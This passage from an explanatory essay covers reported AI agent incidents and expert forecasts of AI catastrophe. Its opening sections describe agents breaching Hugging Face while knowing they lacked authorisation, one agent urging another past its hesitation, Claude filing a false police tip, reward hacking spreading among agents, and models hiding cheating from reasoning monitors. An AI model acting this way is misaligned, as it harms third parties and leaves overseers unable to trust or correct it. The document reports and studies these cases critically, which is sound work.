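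Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own models the next day.

The attack did not help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct answers, but had read that the test also checked whether an AI had used the intended method. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

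Agents also influenced one another. One stopped because it recognised that running its program on Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products. It locked away the main model responsible, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. METR and Redwood Research carried out a separate investigation, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's premises, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*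 (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The missed signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network fell outside that period, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of them.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model had attacked a real company's website in four test runs.

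These attacks had a different cause. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the real internet. Claude attacked real targets while doing the task it had been given. The people who ran the test made a serious mistake, but the attacks are much weaker evidence of misalignment than cases where agents continue after writing that their actions are unauthorised.

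In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some on US government websites. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

In one case, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not forbid submitting forms. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the White House announced that AI companies must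 notify anyone affected by such incidents.

METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The number found depends on who searches and how hard, just as the number in the AI Incident Database depends on what journalists report. Anthropic found its first three cases only because it went back through old transcripts.

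### Do agents learn to cheat from one another?

Investigators can't rerun the Hugging Face attack with one thing changed, so it is hard to know how much the agents' messages mattered. Researchers can rerun an experiment that way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a dishonest one could pass the faulty test by a method its instructions prohibited.

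Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work. The results below come from several of them.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that the team accepts any code that passes | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, with the label "accepted" | 94% |
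| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |

The label made a large difference, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. But many copied even a rejected cheat, possibly because it showed them a method that worked. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent other agents from copying it if they can still see it.

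Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three further rounds, the overall rate rose from 11% to 30%, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

The cheating did not always persist. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

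Models also differed in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test, so the percentages do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The main lesson is that a company that tests each agent alone might find that 7% cheat and then put the same agents in a team where nearly all of them do.

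### A warning sign or ordinary carelessness?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, also calls it a warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and thinks it might be the last one people get. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that such an attack had been only a matter of time and saw it as evidence of a huge blind spot in AI policy (*The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026). On this reading, the attack shows that capable agents will pursue a goal by means their makers never approved, and that stronger agents could do so with much worse results.

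Others think the agents are a distraction. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the company neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack. She also says that stories about rogue AI are convenient for OpenAI, because they make its models look powerful and shift the blame away from people. Lawfare similarly criticises the company for presenting the attack as something other than negligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from a term used by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however careful their operators are.

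The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that ExploitGym systems exist to break into servers, so breaking into them was not a sign of a rogue agent. He says the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

OpenAI's own findings support much of the criticism. It had run these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. When it later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have avoided the attack if it had used the protections it already had.

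But carelessness explains only how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face, not why they tried. Newport is right that the test required hacking, but only of a particular target. Some agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The secret messages had also started during training, before these tests began. The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI has to fix both its security and its agents' behavior.

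### How much do these incidents show about existential risk?

The incidents give some support to instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, a goal nobody had given them. The Hugging Face attack is therefore a small example of agents pursuing power. They seem to have wanted the access to pass a test, and nothing in the attack suggests that they would have gone on to seek control over people.

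Thorstad's point that language models understand what people want is also less reassuring after the attack. The agents understood at least well enough to write that what they were doing was unauthorised, and many of them continued anyway. Others refused, so training can evidently produce agents whose understanding affects what they do.

Several assessments put the existential risk from the models of their time very low. In a pilot report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) found a very low but not completely negligible risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a severe loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that its newer models had limited misalignment that depended on the situation,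 but no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and all three assessments came before the attack on Hugging Face.

Even so, the attack mostly fits them. The agents tended to undermine human control, at least with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI gave them the opportunity. But they weren't capable enough to cause a severe loss of control. They worked on computers that OpenAI could switch off, got in one another's way and kept going for days to satisfy a check that didn't exist. People began stopping them on the day the alarm sounded. Models like these probably pose a low existential risk but a high risk of further break-ins.

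That conclusion could soon be outdated, because ability is the requirement changing fastest. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls that sceptics used to dismiss the idea of dangerous AI because someone would have to "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies later obtained it by ordinary means. This is a good reason not to count on the agents staying clumsy, though it doesn't prove that they will gain every ability they lack.

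Much therefore depends on whether developers can correct the tendency before the ability grows. OpenAI is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and it now monitors their written reasoning more widely. The training could make the monitoring less reliable. Vaid cites earlier research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. If the new training had the same effect, OpenAI's monitors would raise fewer alarms even though its agents were no safer.

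## How likely do experts and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because AI has never caused one. The figures people quote are the opinions of researchers and forecasters, and they range from almost zero to near certainty. In the latest edition of the largest survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Forecasters with good records have usually given much lower figures. The two groups disagree about AI, but they have also answered questions about different outcomes and periods.

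### Who gave the estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Both groups gave separate figures for AI.

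AI researchers have answered similar questions in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences gave in late 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

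The most recent forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Panel members made separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

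Two smaller projects had narrower aims. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI tried to work out why. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, using a much broader definition of catastrophe.

### A resignation and two public figures

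On 8 September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports Coxon's claim, made without giving a probability, that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

Coxon had spent three years training models at the two companies, only four months of it at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left before he owned any of his Anthropic shares, so he had no stake there to protect by making its technology sound powerful. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him telling CNN that current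 models pose no risk of extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Like Coxon, he thought present models posed little risk. He feared a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning one.

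The next day the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure, and he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he called it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, while accepting that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. These remarks are in some tension. The best defence is that someone who knows very little about a danger has no grounds for being 99% sure that it won't happen.

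### The estimates side by side

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | Experts about 3%, superforecasters about 0.4% (medians) |
| Grace and colleagues: 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | "Future AI advances" cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same survey: 661 other researchers | The same outcome, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
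| The same survey: 655 other researchers | The same outcome, caused by "future AI advances" | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | The first 2023 wording | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Adversarial collaboration: 22 people | AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.08%, 1% and 2% (medians) |
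| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 5% and 10% (medians) |
| LEAP, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% (medians) |
| Saeri and colleagues: 272 experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm to society | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks (means) |
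| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |

Estimates of about 10% are common, but they refer to very different outcomes. Hubinger's was for the death of everyone within ten years. The AI researchers could also count permanent disempowerment, and their estimates had no time limit. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance, if AI progresses rapidly, of a disaster by 2100 that most of humanity could survive. They must therefore think extinction is less likely than 10%, although they were not asked about disempowerment.

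### What the period does to a figure

Hubinger's 10% looks about three times as high as the 3% that experts gave in 2022. But Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and theirs covers 78. If the risk is the same every year, the total risk over n years is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the risk in one year. A total of 10% over ten years works out at about 1.05% a year, and 3% over 78 years at about 0.04% a year. Measured this way, the first risk is about 27 times as high as the second. At 1.05% a year, the total would reach 56% after 78 years.

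Hubinger probably doesn't assume a steady risk, since he fears one particular development. If someone builds a superintelligence in the next few years and it turns out to be safe, most of the danger may have passed, so his estimate for the whole century might be only a little higher than his estimate for the decade. The conversion makes the two estimates comparable, but we can't tell from it how either side spreads the risk over time.

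LEAP's experts gave figures for three dates, which allows a rough estimate of the yearly risk. If progress is rapid, their medians imply about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. Hubinger's yearly figure is about five times their figure for the years before 2050, and is for a far worse outcome.

People often get the period wrong when they repeat these figures. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", then describes his estimate as a 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. That change more than doubles the yearly risk. Hinton's own figures barely change with the period. In October he gave 10–20% for the next few decades, only slightly more than the 10% he had found reasonable for one decade.

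### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets people learn from one another anonymously. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and gave their reasons. In October, and again in November, they saw the others' anonymous answers and could change their ratings. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading others' reasons can clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstanding the question.

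Each expert judged how severe a risk would be only if they knew the subject, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once on the assumption that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that organisations and governments would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

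| Risk | Average severity without new measures | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

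The study puts familiar and extreme harms on the same scale, which is its great advantage, but the scale makes them look more alike than they are. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought it much less likely to cause a catastrophe. This is because the steps between levels are hugely unequal. "Substantial" harm means up to 99 casualties, while "severe" harm can mean up to a million deaths. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with equal chances of being negligible or catastrophic, even though the second has a far higher expected harm.

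The experts' 10% also covers outcomes less severe than extinction or mass death. A loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost, counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that each year. Harm to society, such as a global collapse of democracy, could also count.

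The percentages can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, there would be an 85% chance of at least one. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

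They compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definition explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. If one happens, they gave about a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by that year. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths instead of 50.

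One explanation is that the Delphi study also counts slow and intangible harm. Another is that its experts specialise in AI risk, some volunteered, and each rated the dangers they work on. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, no more than 27% picked any single risk. The study is better evidence of which risks specialists take seriously, and how much they expect ordinary precautions to help, than of the exact chance of a disaster.

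### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues assigned their three wordings at random, so we can see how much the wording mattered. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of the ways together. Yet the researchers who read the question about losing control gave a median of 10%, while those who read the broader question gave 5%. The same thing happened in 2022. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

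Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median. The researchers may have expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

The way people express a probability can matter even more. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

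Medians can also exaggerate a change of opinion. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when a few people move from 5% to 10%. In the newer survey, 51% of answers to the three wordings were 10% or higher, just enough to put their median at 10%.

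### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked the audience of an event at Harvard a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. The organisers had also added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may have raised the estimates further.

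Surveys of researchers have a milder form of this problem. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and only 10% did in the newer survey. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and found no sign of a large bias. But the newer survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

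Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviewers found their subjects through personal contacts and say the group is not representative. Employees know the newest systems best, but some joined these companies because they already believed AI was extremely dangerous, so they may be more worried than other researchers.

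Estimates from famous individuals are even harder to use. Grey and Segerie list figures from 10–20% for Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and note that many of those listed give no time period and mean different things by "doom". Paul Christiano's 46%, for example, covers any way in which humanity irreversibly ruins its future soon after building powerful AI, while he put the chance that most people die at 20%.

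Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with a range of 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. The models' agreement adds almost no evidence about the risk, because they probably learned the figure from published surveys and writing about them. Kauk warns that the models' answers may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

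### How good were the earlier forecasts?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

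AI researchers have brought their forecasts forward too. In 2022 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date had moved to 2047, as Grace and colleagues report, and in the December 2024 survey it was 2042, according to Portfolio. The shift suggests that AI progressed faster than researchers had expected, though nobody can check the dates themselves yet.

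The experts' higher estimates of extinction are not necessarily the better ones. Faster progress does seem to make a catastrophe more likely, and LEAP's experts gave figures about five times as high for rapid progress as for slow. But experts in the tournament also expected too much from climate technology. They forecast that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect more dramatic change than other people do, which happened to help them on AI.

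The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute also found no link between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record on short-term questions doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

The next few years won't show whose forecasts of human extinction are right. We can test a weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain by checking whether it rains on about one such day in ten, but extinction has no base rate, meaning a record of how often it happens in similar cases. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives the next ten years, someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance will have done only slightly better than someone who gave it 10%, because they gave survival a 99.9% and a 90% chance respectively. That difference is too small to show who was right.

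### Why do experts disagree so much?

AI experts may disagree about the risk of catastrophe partly because some know little about the arguments for it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to become an agent with drives of its own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research, and 63% of those surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name.

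Learning the arguments about AI's dangers would not necessarily make the less worried experts more worried. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about those dangers, and most of the safety researchers in Field's study came from a single fellowship programme. The most worried experts were also slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, so either group could attribute the other's view to a lack of knowledge.

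Ignorance of the other side's reasons can't explain the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. People on both sides spent months studying each other's reasons, and their estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100 at the end.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to find the source of such disagreements. They used AI models to break the guests' arguments into facts, forecasts, definitions, values and claims about cause and effect. On existential risk, the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. They differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect.

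Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures to each danger as it appears, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and thinks a single failure could leave no second chance. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and people may not mention all their reasons. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, evidence could eventually narrow their disagreement, particularly evidence about whether people can detect and correct failures as AI becomes more capable.

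### Are the figures unscientific?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in September that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. Shendruk similarly objects to Hubinger's 10%, which she thinks makes a wild claim seem authoritative without any data to support it. Hinton has admitted much of this himself, saying that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

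The critics are right that these figures are not measurements. Nobody derived them from data the way an insurer works out the risk of a house fire, and it would be silly to argue over whether the true figure is 10% or 12%. But Huang's objection that such figures have no scientific basis applies equally to very low estimates, such as 0.1%.

Hinton replied that he wanted to convey that the danger was serious, not to make a prediction. He said that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. Someone who refuses to estimate the risk but gets into the car anyway is still acting as if it were low enough to accept. Similarly, if a government would forbid a new AI system that had a 10% chance of killing everyone, then by allowing one it is acting as though the chance is below 10%. Stating a number at least lets other people ask where it came from.

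Still, a decision gives only a rough limit on the odds a person assigns to catastrophe, and people who disagree about those odds can agree on what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. The questions differed, so support for a slowdown may have risen less than these figures suggest.

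## Does AI reduce other existential risks by more than it adds?

The experts' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe don't subtract the disasters from other sources, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, that advanced AI might prevent. On the best-known estimates, AI would add more existential risk over the next century than it removed, even if it protected people perfectly from everything else. The balance looks better for AI over several centuries, and better still to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. It also depends on whether delaying AI would make it safer.

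### Risks that build up and risks that people run once

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished state risks from step risks. *State vs. step risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular situation, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Building the first superintelligence is the usual example.

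State risks such as nuclear war last as long as the world stays in its current state, so they are a reason to build protective AI quickly. AI's own step risk comes from the transition itself, so it is a reason to build AI at whichever date makes that transition safest. A family on a flood plain faces a similar choice if it can reach higher ground only by crossing a frozen river. The flood is a state risk, and falling through the ice is a step risk. The family should wait if the ice is getting thicker and a flood isn't too likely in the meantime, but should go now if the ice is melting.

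*Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that in 2014 he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The post also describes an objection based on the "Great Filter", a name for whatever stops most planets from producing civilisations that spread visibly through space. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, something destroys nearly every civilisation at about our stage. AI is a poor candidate, because machines that destroyed their makers could spread through space themselves, so other dangers might be larger than they look. But the filter could lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, so the argument is weak evidence about the present century.

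### The balance over one century

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the best-known figures for comparing AI with other dangers. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about 1 in 6 from all sources and about 1 in 10 from AI. He gave engineered pandemics about 1 in 30, nuclear war about 1 in 1,000, and all natural disasters together about 1 in 10,000. By these estimates, AI that could deflect every asteroid would make almost no difference to the total, so AI would have to protect people from dangers that people create to reduce it substantially.

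If the risks are independent, humanity survives the century only by surviving both AI and everything else. Calling the risk from everything else x gives

(1 − 1/10) × (1 − x) = 1 − 1/6

so x is about 7.4%. Taking that as the total for a world without advanced AI, the net risk depends on what AI does to the other dangers:

| AI's own risk | Effect of AI on other risks | Total risk over the century | Net risk from AI |
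|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 16.7% | +9.3 points |
| 10% | Halves them | 13.3% | +5.9 points |
| 10% | Removes them | 10% | +2.6 points |
| 10% | Makes them half as large again | 20% | +12.6 points |
| 2% | Halves them | 5.6% | −1.8 points |

Ord thought AI posed a greater existential risk this century than everything else combined, so on his figures it would add more risk over that period than it removed, even if it eliminated all the other risks. If AI halved the other risks, its own risk would have to be below about 3.8% for the total to fall.

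The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which covered only extinction, lead to a similar conclusion. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.4% from AI and 1% from all causes, which leaves about 0.6% for everything else. If AI halved that 0.6%, the total would be about 0.7% with AI and 0.6% without it. On the same assumption, the experts' medians of 3% and 6% imply about 4.5% with AI and 3.1% without it. These calculations are rough because medians for separate questions don't have to fit together. But although the two groups disagree by a factor of six or more about how dangerous the century is, both attribute a large share of the danger to AI. AI would therefore have to remove most of the other risk to break even.

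Another weakness is that Ord's estimates for pandemics and war may already include some help or harm from AI, because he was forecasting the actual century and thought advanced AI was likely. The 7.4% figure is therefore only a proxy for the risk in a world that never builds advanced AI.

Over a longer period, the result can change, because people run the step risk once but benefit from the protection for as long as it lasts. Suppose AI halves the other risks and every later century is like this one. Humanity's chance of surviving n centuries is then 0.926ⁿ without AI and 0.9 × 0.963ⁿ with it. The two are equal after about 2.7 centuries, at about 81%. After a thousand years, the chance is about 62% with AI and 46% without it.

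That is the best argument that AI could reduce existential risk overall, but it requires the background risk to stay the same for centuries. If people found other ways to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, AI would have less to protect them from. And if AI made the other risks worse, as it would by contributing to an arms race, developing it would never reduce the total risk.

### Would it pay to wait?

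A world that never builds advanced AI may also be the wrong comparison, because if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, the practical question is when. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international ban, seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

Suppose people could build AI now or in ten years, and that AI would halve a background risk of 7.4% a century. Waiting would mean ten more years without that protection, which would reduce humanity's chance of long-term survival by about 0.4%. The delay is worthwhile if it brings AI's own risk down from 10% to 9.6% or less. More generally, people should keep waiting as long as a year of safety work removes more risk than a year without AI's protection adds. On Ord's figures, it would do so unless safety work were going very badly.

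The calculation assumes that the only dangers during the wait are those that would exist without AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) questions this by dividing AI's own danger into state risk and step risk. State risk comes from models in use, which can act against their developers' intentions, and it accumulates the longer they are used. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, because nobody knows its properties yet. Slowing down spreads the same improvements over more months, so it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A full pause stops step risk while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. In either case, people gain only if they use the time to make AI safer.

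Gan works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's estimates. At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. In this scenario, the chance of permanently losing control of AI during that period is 75%. A regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1% a month, but doesn't want to delay any stage of development by more than a year in case a rival catches up.

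The company could first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original development schedule. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. In the scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

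But those figures hold only if safety research works well enough. The most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety methods, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they were only half as productive as Gan assumes in the main case, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. The 75% is a forecasting group's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The scenario shows that a short delay could be worth a great deal or very little, depending on the size of that reduction.

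Real pauses can also go wrong in several ways that Bostrom lists. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. A pause could also come too early, achieve nothing and make people less willing to try again. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and to time it for when researchers can study the most dangerous systems. They don't show that faster development would be safer, since a race has most of the same problems.

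### What has AI done to other dangers so far?

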